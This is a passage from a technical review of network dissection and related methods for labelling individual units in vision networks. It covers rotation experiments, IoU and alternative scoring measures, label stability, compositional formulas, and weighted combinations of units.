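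All these networks are now old, and a brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no count of single-unit IoU detectors for a modern convolutional network or vision transformer, although such counts may exist. Yan and colleagues ran network dissection on ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, and on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but they measured how stable the labels were when the probing images changed. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels the neurons of vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, which compares a unit's responses with words through a separate image-and-text network. CLIP-Dissect uses no masks, so the paper's numbers are not comparable with IoU counts. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses network dissection to name learned combinations of units rather than single units.

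### Rotating a layer

Finding many matched units doesn't show that units are the right things to count. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, which give 256 readings at each position of the map. These readings are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each unit. Any other direction in this space defines an artificial unit, whose reading is a weighted sum of the 256 original readings. The artificial unit also has a map, which network dissection can score in the same way.

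Bau and colleagues' default hypothesis was that most directions in the space match some concept. If so, single units match concepts only because they are directions, and there is no reason to study them in particular. Bau and colleagues chose this default because Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations of units seemed as meaningful as single ones. The rival hypothesis is that matching directions are unusual and that training aligns them with single units.

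The two hypotheses predict different results from replacing all the units with artificial ones. If most directions match a concept, the matched concepts should change but their number should stay about the same. If training has aligned concepts with the axes, the number should fall.

The researchers chose the new directions by filling a 256 by 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers, then making its columns perpendicular and of length one. The resulting matrix, Q, is a random rotation of the space. It preserves the distances and angles between points, so no information is lost. Each artificial unit mixes all 256 original units, typically with weights of about 1/16 in size.

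A network can use the rotated readings and still classify every image exactly as before. Write f(x) for the readings that image x produces and g for the rest of the network, so that the output is g(f(x)). The rotated readings are r = Qf(x). Now let the rest of the network begin by reversing the rotation:

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

Because QᵀQ leaves every point where it was, g′(Qf(x)) equals g(f(x)).

For example, suppose a tree unit outputs t = 4, a car unit outputs c = 2, and the next layer computes 3t + c = 14. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces the two units with (t + c)/√2 = 4.24 and (c − t)/√2 = −1.41. If the next layer's weights change from 3 and 1 to 2.83 and −1.41, it still computes 12 + 2 = 14. The output is the same, but the tree unit is gone, and one of the new units responds to both trees and cars.

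After the full rotation, conv5 had 80% fewer unique detectors, meaning distinct concepts matched by at least one unit. The researchers also rotated from the original axes to Q in small steps, and the number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. The number fell in both, and it fell more in the Places network, which had more detectors before the rotation.

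They also tested whether the later layers could learn to use rotated readings without being given Qᵀ. They froze the layers up to the pooling step after conv5, then reset and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network's units match concepts.

The 80% fall is strong evidence against the default hypothesis, but it may overstate how much the matches worsened. The measure counts only concepts that score above a cut-off, so if a rotated unit scores 0.035 where the original scored 0.05, the concept counts as completely lost. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared the best single unit with the best rotated unit for five concepts, and the single unit had the higher IoU for most of them. For heads, the two units' top images looked equally consistent, but the rotated unit had a lower IoU across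 the dataset. That may explain the earlier report by Szegedy and colleagues, who judged directions by the images that activated them most.

The experiment shows that a network's own axes match concepts better than random ones, but it doesn't show that they match better than all others. With 256 axes, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so random rotations would miss better directions even if they existed. Better directions do seem to exist. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) report in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* that a learned rotation matches Broden's concepts better than the original units in several networks.

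### Why the axes are special

The rotation experiment doesn't explain why training would align concepts with single units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the network's architecture. If a layer only multiplies and adds, its output can be rotated and the rotation reversed in the next layer's weights without changing the network's output, so nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes. An activation function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting axes a privileged basis.

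The most common activation function is ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero. If two units have sums of 4 and −4, ReLU turns them into 4 and 0. Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives 0 and −5.66, and ReLU turns both into 0. The later layers then receive the same inputs as they would if both original sums had been zero, so no change to their weights can recover the lost information.

The rotation in the 2017 experiment was harmless because Bau and colleagues applied it to the readings after ReLU, where the next layer can undo it. During training, a network can't move freely from one set of axes to another, because rotating the sums before ReLU changes what the network computes.

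Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that the only invertible linear changes before a ReLU that later weights can always undo are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. Both leave the set of axes in place. To test this, they changed the sums entering a ReLU in a small five-layer image classifier, froze the layers up to that point and trained the rest further. Reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did.

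They then repeated the rotation experiment on three ImageNet classifiers. Each block in a standard ResNet-50 adds its result to its input and applies ReLU to the sum. In this network, the number of matched units fell with rotation, as in AlexNet. The number stayed about the same in a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU and rose in a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point.

This is good evidence that ReLU gives single units their advantage, because the two ResNets differ mainly in whether they use ReLU. It isn't conclusive, because the networks without ReLU had far fewer matched units to begin with, which left less room for a fall. ReLU also doesn't explain the rise in the ConvNeXt, where we would expect no change if this account were right.

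*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests the same idea by moving the special directions instead of removing them. It uses new activation functions that single out directions other than the axes. After training, the networks' activations clustered only around those directions.

For vision transformers, it therefore matters where we read a unit. Elhage and colleagues give the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer adds to, as an example without a privileged basis. The units inside a transformer's small feed-forward networks do pass through an activation function, unlike the entries in the residual stream. A transformer could have object concepts even if few entries in its residual stream matched them, because nothing there encourages concepts to line up with single entries.

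An older explanation for a loss of detectors fits this account less well. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, to an AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5% but the number of detectors fell considerably. They suggested that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, but did not test this. ResNet and DenseNet also use batch normalization, yet they had more detectors than any other architecture.

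If the axes are special, networks trained separately might also learn similar units. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares small ResNets trained from different random starting weights and finds that their individual units match better than they do after a random rotation. The match is only partial. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. When they connected the two by only reordering and rescaling units, the joined network lost up to about 10% accuracy at most layers, while with a general linear map it lost almost none. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) likewise concludes that the choice of axes matters but that no single set of axes is necessary for good accuracy.

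Activation functions make concepts more likely to line up with single units but don't guarantee it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) finds that units that tend to be active together with many others are harder to interpret than units active alone. Elhage and colleagues describe an opposing pressure, which they call superposition. A layer can represent more features than it has units if few of those features occur at once, but then the features can't each have their own unit.

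## How well a label describes what a unit responds to

A unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, even if the match is poor. For "airplane" to describe a unit well, the unit should be active on airplanes and inactive on most other things, but a high IoU rank doesn't guarantee either.

### What human raters accepted

Bau and colleagues checked their 2017 labels on an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each unit, Mechanical Turk workers saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of those regions. The check covered only units with a confirmed human description. A second group of raters judged those human descriptions, which gives a standard for comparison.

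| Layer | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted | Automatic as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 82% | 37% | 45% |
| conv2 | 76% | 56% | 74% |
| conv3 | 83% | 54% | 65% |
| conv4 | 82% | 59% | 72% |
| conv5 | 91% | 71% | 78% |

In conv5, 71% of the 194 units tested is about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. The layer's other 62 units had no agreed human description, so the check can't show whether their automatic labels were right.

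The automatic labels did worst in the first layer. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary, because Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of that layer's units. The automatic labels did almost as well in conv2 as in conv5 relative to the human descriptions. Raters also accepted human descriptions most often in conv5, so part of the improvement with depth may come from objects being easier to name than shapes and textures.

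Two labels can fit the same pictures. For one conv4 unit, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and the program chose "crosswalk". Photographs of window blinds could help decide between them, because a crosswalk unit should not respond to blinds. Raters who see only the unit's top images don't have this evidence.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues ran a similar check on a generator of living rooms. People gave a consistent label to 201 of the 512 units in one layer. Network dissection had a confident label for 154 of those, and raters accepted 149 of the 154 (97%, compared with 71% for AlexNet). The 97% leaves out the 47 units that people labeled consistently but for which network dissection had no confident label. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 74%, which is close to the AlexNet result.

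People labeled one living-room unit "sofa", while network dissection labeled it "ceiling". The people had looked at the 20 images that activated the unit most. Network dissection had used 1,000 images, and beyond the top 20, many of the active regions were on ceilings. Each label was reasonable for the images it was based on, but "ceiling" describes more of what activates the unit.

This is a general weakness of human checks. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, point out that a unit's most activating images are extreme cases that may not represent its usual behaviour. If raters accept a label for those images, that doesn't show that the label fits the unit as a whole.

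### Partial overlap and low scores

Freiesleben (2023) gives a broader critique in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He doubts that single units represent human concepts, though he accepts that networks probably learn some of these concepts, because parts of a trained network are useful for new tasks. He also thinks networks learn concepts that people don't use, because changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon.

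For Freiesleben, a unit represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing it takes away or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Testing the second condition requires ablation experiments, but he argues that network dissection provides weak evidence even for the first.

He objects that the best example units have an IoU of only about 0.3, and that Bau and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.04 without explaining why. He also describes a score of 0.04 as a match in 4% of cases, which is a misreading, because IoU is not a share of cases. It combines two different shares. Let x be the share of the unit's active pixels that lie on the concept, and y the share of the concept's pixels on which the unit is active. Then

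1/IoU = 1/x + 1/y − 1

Suppose 90% of a unit's active pixels lie on dogs, but they cover only 30% of the dog pixels because the unit is active only on heads. Its IoU is 0.29. A second unit that covers 90% of the dog pixels, but has only 30% of its active pixels on dogs, has the same IoU. Most people would call the first unit a reasonable detector of part of a dog, while the second is mostly active on other things. Reporting both percentages alongside the IoU would distinguish them.

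A label can therefore be good even when its IoU is modest, especially since coarse maps and the fixed threshold keep scores low even for well-matched units. But Freiesleben is right that an IoU above 0.04 is weak evidence by itself, particularly for a small concept.

He also points out that only a small fraction of units score above the 0.04 threshold for any concept, even in ResNet, which had the most matched concepts of any architecture in the 2017 comparison. About a quarter of Broden's concepts match at least one unit, and "airplane" matches up to 37 units.

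Bau and colleagues had already said they expected networks to spread some information over several units. They aimed to measure how much of a layer lines up with single concepts, so a unit with a low score is a finding rather than a failure of the method. This is a good defence of network dissection as a measurement, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that networks generally store each concept in its own unit, which is the claim Freiesleben mainly criticises.

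The unmatched concepts are weaker evidence for his view than they seem. A network that classifies scenes has little need to distinguish all 1,197 concepts, and some concepts cover too many or too few pixels for any unit to count as a match.

### Concepts missing from the list

A unit may also score poorly because the right concept is not on the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed adding more concepts to Broden. In the living-room generator, for example, one unit consistently responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, like those around a widescreen film. It had no confident label because the reference segmenter had no category for them.

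A gap in the list can also produce a misleading label instead of a low score. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest labels beyond a fixed vocabulary. It starts with ten class names from ImageNet: the five that activate the unit most and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, the language model uses the scores so far to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model then proposes one more concept that summarises the three highest-scoring ones.

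For one unit in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the best starting label was "pool table", with a score of 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the third round the language model suggested "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, whereas a program restricted to the starting list would have chosen "pool table".

Across the networks that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, the language model supplied the winning label for 25% of units on average. This figure probably overstates how much the fixed list matters. The program keeps the highest-scoring label, so adding candidates can raise the best score but never lower it.

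The researchers also checked the labels against thousands of real photographs instead of generated pictures. A separate image-and-text network rated how well each label fitted each photograph, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the unit's activations. The average correlation was 0.047 for the final labels and 0.045 for the best labels from the starting list. The starting list did better in three of the six combinations of network and training data. New words clearly help with some units, such as the weightlifting unit, but the average gain on this measure was very small.

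### Activity below the threshold

Network dissection counts a unit as active only at its top 0.5% or 1% of positions, so the score ignores how the unit's activation varies everywhere else. A unit might be strongly active on airplanes and moderately active on birds. If its activations on birds all fall below the threshold, they don't affect its score for "airplane", even though later layers receive them too.

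However, the method uses much more of a unit's activity than human raters see. In the 2020 study, the top 1% of positions across 36,500 photographs was about 71,500 positions per unit, while raters usually see 15 or 20 images. The larger sample allowed the program to find the ceilings that people had missed. Fitting the threshold to each concept, as Bau and colleagues did for generators, also helps when a concept covers a large area, but it still reduces the unit's activity to yes or no.

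### False alarms

In *Are There Any "Object Detectors" in the Hidden Layers of CNNs Trained to Identify Objects or Scenes?*, Gale, Bowers and colleagues (2020) challenged the description of units as object detectors. They used two standard measures from signal detection, the hit rate (the share of images with the object on which the unit is active) and the false-alarm rate (the share of images without the object on which it is active). The most selective units they studied had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. They found the same problem in units from VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers had described as object detectors.

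When a concept is rare, most of a unit's activations can be false alarms even if its false-alarm rate is low. In the simulated rare-concept case from Yan and colleagues, the unit is active on only 4.9% of the samples without the concept, but these make up 98% of the samples that activate it. The airplane unit in VGG-16 would have the same problem on ordinary photographs.

A unit can be informative even when most of its activations are false alarms. In the simulated case, the concept is present in 0.1% of all samples but in 1.8% of those that activate the unit. A network could combine several such clues to reach a reliable answer, but it would be misleading to say that the unit detects the concept.

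IoU accounts for false alarms, which is why the simulated unit scored well below the usual cut-off. False alarms are a more serious problem for evaluations that look only at images with high activations or only at images that contain the concept.

### Sanity checks for the scoring formula

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, studied 18 ways of scoring how well a label describes what a unit responds to. They observed that nearly all published evaluations compare a list of how active the unit is on each input with a list of whether the concept is present in each input. An input may be a whole image, a pixel or a piece of text. The evaluations differ in the inputs, the source of the concept labels and the formula that compares the lists.

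Their example is a unit that is active only on pets. The probing dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three.

| Label | Share of active images that show the concept ("recall") | Share of images with the concept that activate the unit ("precision") | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
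| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the three measures, only IoU scores "pet" above every other label. "Pet" ties with "animal" on recall, because every image that activates the unit shows an animal, and with "dog" and "cat" on precision, because the unit is active on every dog and every cat.

The names "recall" and "precision" may seem swapped, because Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Their recall is what we would call precision if we were using the unit to find the concept. The same three researchers use the names the other way round in their later paper on the stability of labels.

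Asking raters whether a phrase fits a unit's most activating images measures recall in the 2025 sense, so raters could accept "animal" for the pet unit as readily as "pet". This is another reason to be cautious about the 97% acceptance rate in the living-room generator, although the problem affects specific labels such as "sofa" less than general ones such as "furniture".

The researchers turned the example into two tests. The missing labels test starts with the correct concept and removes each positive label with probability one half, to imitate a description that is too specific. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels has about doubled, to imitate a description that is too general. A good measure should give a lower score after either change.

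They tried this on units from image and language networks, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. For each measure, they counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passed if the share was above 90% in both tests, for both the real and the simulated units. These are some of the results for real units:

| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Overall result |
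|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |

F1 combines recall and precision into one number, and AUPRC summarises the trade-off between them over all possible thresholds. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity compare the two lists without first reducing the unit's activity to yes or no. Only five of the 18 measures pass, and all five are in the table.

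Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 0.1% of images and a unit matches it perfectly. Removing half the labels creates a mismatch on 0.05% of images, so accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, too small a change to count. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 because it ignores images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent.

This is good evidence that IoU is a sensible choice of formula. But Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing both tests as necessary for a reliable measure, not sufficient. The tests change the correct label at random, one by removing half of it and the other by expanding it, whereas real mistakes often involve things that appear together. For example, a unit that responds to runways might get the label "airplane" because the two appear together in so many photographs. The researchers repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories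 and got nearly the same results, but a broader category is still a different kind of mistake from a neighbouring object.

They also compared the measures on units whose correct label they knew, mostly units in the final layer, where each unit stands for one output class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a label and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and IoU 0.81. F1 had the same result as IoU because the two always rank pairings in the same order. Precision reached 0.80, only 0.01 below IoU, despite failing the sanity checks.

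The researchers think measures using the full range of activations did better because a yes-or-no threshold discards useful information and no single threshold suits every unit. This supports the objection that network dissection ignores too much of a unit's activity. However, correlation between whole images would lose information about where the object is, which is the main thing segmentation masks add.

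### Changing the probing images

A good label should also not depend on which photographs happened to be in the probing dataset. Yan and colleagues tested this by bootstrapping, a standard way to estimate how much a result varies from sample to sample. They drew images at random from the probing dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set was as large as the original. Some images appear several times in such a set, and about 37% of the original images don't appear. They ran network dissection on 100 of these sets and counted how often each unit received its most frequent label.

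| Network | Average share of runs with the most frequent label | Average number of labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 |

For ConvNeXt, even the most frequent label appeared in fewer than three runs out of ten. If we had run network dissection only once, as researchers usually do, we would have reported a label for each unit with no sign that another sample of images would probably have produced a different one. A likely explanation is that many ConvNeXt units match several labels weakly, with nearly equal scores, so a small change in the images can change which label scores highest. This would fit with the low number of matched units that Godfrey and colleagues found in a ConvNeXt, but we can't confirm the explanation from the stability figures alone.

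Not all labelling methods are this unstable. CLIP-Dissect, which uses no masks, was less stable than network dissection on ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, but on ConvNeXt its most frequent label appeared in 53.7% of runs. Yan and colleagues suggest that location information makes network dissection more stable, which would explain the results on ResNet-50 and the vision transformer but not the one on ConvNeXt.

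They propose reporting a set of labels that covers most of the runs, instead of a single label. They also prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by some fixed margin. Neither assumption holds for a unit whose concept is missing from the list. For example, if "weightlifting" is not on the list, a unit that responds to weightlifting could be wrongly labelled "pool table" in all 100 runs.

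Resampling also can't correct for what the original collection lacks. If all the airplanes in it are on runways, all the airplanes in the new sets will be too.

### Testing labels on new and edited images

Kopf and colleagues propose avoiding the limits of a fixed collection by making new images. An image generator produces pictures of a unit's label, and the researcher compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. They checked this procedure on output units whose classes were known. A picture generated from the correct label had a 98% to 99% chance of activating the unit more than a control photograph did, compared with 44% to 49% for a random label.

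They used this to compare several labelling methods that don't rely on IoU. In a ResNet-18, they found that labels from all the methods generally fitted less well in lower layers, as in Bau and colleagues' check of AlexNet, and they suggest that ordinary language may be poor at describing the patterns that early layers respond to.

Generated pictures are better at exposing a wrong label than one that is too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of dalmatians may activate it just as strongly as pictures of dogs in general, so the label "dalmatian" would get a high score. Oikarinen and colleagues found this bias in both measures that Kopf and colleagues use.

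Zaigrajew and colleagues tried a more direct test in 2026. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit, used an image-editing model to remove the object named by the unit's label, and measured the unit's activation again. The units came from the last pooling layer of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. The labels came from LINE rather than IoU, but the same test would work for any label that names a visible object.

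In the main examples, removing a volcano from the image reduced one unit's activation to almost zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. Removing or altering a barometer reduced a third unit's activation. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation across photographs because the rest of the scene stays roughly the same. If the volcano unit had been responding to the sky or the landscape around the volcano, its activation should have stayed fairly high.

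The test also failed in several ways. For some photographs, the editing model left part of the object in place. For one unit, it also changed unrelated parts of the scene, and the activation rose in one of the six photographs shown. Some edited images had a different resolution from the originals, which could lower the activation even if the edit removed nothing important. The researchers noticed this problem when they used more images, and they conclude that a person still has to inspect the edits.

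Even a clean edit that removes a volcano from a photograph can show only that a unit responds to the volcano in that photograph. It wouldn't reveal whether the unit also responds to other things, either as false alarms or as a second concept. The test also needs a comparison, since any large edit might reduce the unit's activation. Removing a different object of similar size from the same photograph would show how much of the drop was due to the volcano.

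## Several concepts per unit and several units per concept

Network dissection labels each unit with one concept, so if a unit responds to both airplanes and birds, its label names only the higher-scoring one. Scoring units one at a time also misses cases where no single unit matches airplanes but ten units together mark them well. Researchers use logical formulas to describe units that respond to several things, and weighted sums to find concepts spread over many units.

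### Formulas instead of single labels

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the 2017 scoring rule but allowed a label to be a formula built with AND, OR and NOT. They computed the formula's mask pixel by pixel from the masks of its concepts. "Water OR river" covers every pixel in either mask, and "water AND NOT blue" covers the water pixels that aren't blue. The score is the IoU between this combined mask and the unit's active pixels.

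Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels across the dataset, and the masks for "water" and "river" don't overlap. The two masks cover 140 pixels in total. Fifty of those pixels are blue, and the unit is active on only five of the blue ones.

| Label | Pixels covered | Of these, active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 80 | 40 | 40/140 = 0.29 |
| river | 60 | 30 | 30/130 = 0.23 |
| water OR river | 140 | 70 | 70/170 = 0.41 |
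| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 90 | 65 | 65/125 = 0.52 |

These pixel counts are invented, but Mu and Andreas found the last formula for a real unit. OR helps because each concept accounts for a different part of the unit's activity. NOT helps because it removes many pixels where the unit is inactive and few where it is active.

Trying every formula is impractical because, with 1,105 concepts and three ways of attaching each new one (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas of three concepts. Mu and Andreas instead used beam search, which starts with the ten best single concepts, combines each with every other concept in all three ways, keeps the ten best results and repeats. Each step takes about 33,000 comparisons.

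They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, a rise of 68%, and longer formulas added little. For unit 106, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula reached 0.12 and a ten-concept formula 0.17. The ten-concept formula combined pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and other playing areas, and excluded football fields. The unit therefore responds to most sports grounds, which "bullring" describes poorly.

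### Whether a longer formula reveals more

Part of the rise is automatic. Allowing more concepts never lowers the best score, because the search can always keep the shorter formula. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially.

A little algebra shows how easily this happens. Let I be the number of active pixels that a label covers, A the number of all the unit's active pixels, and E the number of pixels that the label covers but where the unit is inactive. Then IoU = I/(A + E). Using OR to add a concept that doesn't overlap with the label brings in h more active pixels and m more inactive ones, so the new score is

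(I + h) / (A + E + m)

The new IoU is higher than the old one whenever h/m exceeds the old IoU. If the old IoU is 0.059, adding a concept raises it when the unit is active on more than 5.6% of the added concept's pixels. That is eleven times the 0.5% we would expect by chance, so most additions to a formula probably reflect some real association. But a concept with only a few labelled photographs could pass by luck, especially since the search tries more than a thousand concepts at each step.

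Some of a formula's improvement over a single label may also come from matching the size of the active region. Joining several small concepts with OR raises the maximum possible IoU, and AND NOT can do the same for a concept that covers too much. Choosing the formula on half of the images and scoring it on the other half could help show whether it describes the unit or only fits the images used to choose it. A formula that captures the unit's behaviour should keep most of its advantage over the single label.

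Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 randomly chosen units with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 responded to a meaningful combination and that the other 40, or 31%, were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of those 88 units, 50 had formulas whose words were related, such as kinds of tower, 10 responded to a narrower version of a Broden concept, and 28 responded to a shared visual pattern although the words had little in common. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, which have no label in Broden.

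The rails unit shows why the 31% is uncertain. Its formula looks like a list of unrelated things, and somebody had to recognise the common pattern in the pictures. Mu and Andreas may have missed such a pattern in some of the 40 units, which would make 31% too high, or seen one where there was none, which would make it too low.

The classifier tended to be more accurate on images that activate units whose formulas have a high IoU, with a correlation of 0.31 between IoU and accuracy across units. This doesn't show that the classifier depends on those units, because scenes full of objects that Broden's labels describe well might be easier to classify.

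### Searching for the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it never tries combinations whose parts score badly on their own. Suppose a unit responds to white curtains. "White" covers far too much of the dataset to score well, and "curtain" includes curtains of other colours. If neither is among the ten best single concepts, the search never tries "white AND curtain".

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026, a preprint first posted in November 2025) describes a search that is guaranteed to avoid this mistake. For each partial formula, the program calculates the largest number of active pixels and the smallest number of inactive pixels that any extension could cover. These two numbers give an upper limit on the IoU of any extension. If that limit is below the best IoU found so far, the program can discard every extension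 without testing it.

The limit is easy to calculate for pixels with only one concept, because joining two concepts with OR adds their counts. A pixel that is both "white" and "curtain" is harder, since adding the counts would count it twice. For pixels like this, the program calculates a minimum and a maximum instead. The whole search takes about as long as an ordinary beam search.

When concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas that beam search found were not the best available. This percentage doesn't measure how much better the best formulas were, and some may have been only slightly better. Exact search also guarantees the best formula only among those that add one new concept at a time, which excludes "(white AND curtain) OR (red AND car)". Most importantly, it picks the formula with the highest IoU even if that score is due to chance.

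### Weaker activations and open vocabularies

The usual threshold keeps only a unit's strongest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco instead sort all of a unit's non-zero activations into groups of similar values and find a separate formula for each group, so a unit could have one formula for its strongest activations and another for its moderate ones. Testing all these groups with the original beam search would take too long, so La Rosa and colleagues use rectangles drawn inside and around each object to estimate scores quickly and skip unpromising formulas.

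They also recommend several measures besides IoU, including separate percentages for false alarms and missed parts. Another test hides everything in the image except the region the formula describes. If the unit's activations change a lot, they depended on the surroundings.

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) scored formulas of up to three concepts on five activation ranges in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. With human masks, the mean IoU fell from 0.219 for the weakest activations to 0.132, 0.102, 0.083 and then 0.070 for the strongest.

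Weak activations usually cover much more of an image than strong ones, and the IoU expected by chance rises with the area covered. If an activation range and a formula were independent and each covered 30% of the pixels, their expected IoU would be 0.09/0.51, or about 0.18. If each covered 1%, it would be about 0.005. A higher IoU for weak activations therefore doesn't show that units match objects best when they are barely active. Comparing ranges fairly requires subtracting the chance score or giving every range the same number of pixels.

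The main purpose of the 2025 paper was to remove the dependence on fixed labels. A user writes a list of concepts, and an open-vocabulary segmentation network, which takes text descriptions of objects as input, produces masks for them. The user can add a missing concept, such as "weightlifting", without anyone drawing new outlines.

To check the quality of the generated masks, La Rosa and Gilpin gave the segmentation network the same vocabulary as a human-labelled dataset. The mean IoU was 0.212 for the weakest activations and 0.079 for the strongest, close to the 0.219 and 0.070 obtained with human masks. The slightly higher score for strong activations doesn't mean that the generated masks are more accurate, because two networks can make the same mistake. Because the vocabulary was the same, the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of adding new words.

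The segmentation network labels every pixel with the concept on its list that fits best, so an incomplete list can produce misleading formulas. If "barbell" is missing, for example, the network may label a barbell's pixels as "pole".

### Combining units to find one concept

When a unit responds to several things, other units can resolve the ambiguity for the rest of the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes a method by O'Mahony and colleagues that uses this. The method takes the images that most activate a polysemantic unit and derives separate concept vectors from the layer's activations on those images. Each vector is a direction in the space of all the layer's units, so it can separate airplanes from birds even if one unit responds to both.

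For each concept, *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) learns one weight for every unit in a layer. At each position in the image, it adds up the weights of the units that are active there and marks the concept as present if the total is above zero.

Suppose the weights for "dog" are +2 for a unit that responds to animal heads, +1 for one that responds to legs and −3 for one that responds to wool. The total is 2 on a dog's head, which the program marks as dog, and 2 − 3 = −1 on a sheep's woolly head, which it doesn't. None of these units could mark dogs alone, because other animals also have heads and legs, and the wool unit is inactive on dogs.

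Fong and Vedaldi worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel masks. They learned the weights and chose the best single unit on one set of images, then measured IoU on another, which guards against overfitting. This table shows how often the weighted sum did at least as well as the best single unit.

| Layer | Concepts for which the weighted sum equalled or beat the best unit |
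|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% |
| conv2 | 86.8% |
| conv3 | 84.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% |
| conv5 | 75.7% |

Combining units made the IoU up to four times as high for some colours. Across several architectures, it improved performance about two to four times in networks trained with labels and five to six times in self-supervised ones. Self-supervised networks may therefore contain more information about objects than one would expect from their low counts of detector units.

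In conv5, a single unit still did better than a weighted sum of units for about a quarter of the concepts. Most of these concepts had few training images or covered less than 1% of an average image, which made the weights hard to learn. This is a limitation of the learning procedure, since a weighted sum could always match the best unit by setting every other weight to zero.

To find out how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the units with the largest weights and learned new weights for them. In conv5, which has 256 units, average segmentation performance peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For the simpler task of deciding whether a concept appears in the image, most categories needed about 50 units to reach their best performance, and scenes about 15.

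The network therefore represents an object with more than one unit but far fewer than all the units in the layer. These numbers are averages for whole categories. They also partly reflect how hard the weights are to learn, because performance for parts and materials fell when more units were available, even though the extra units could only have added information.

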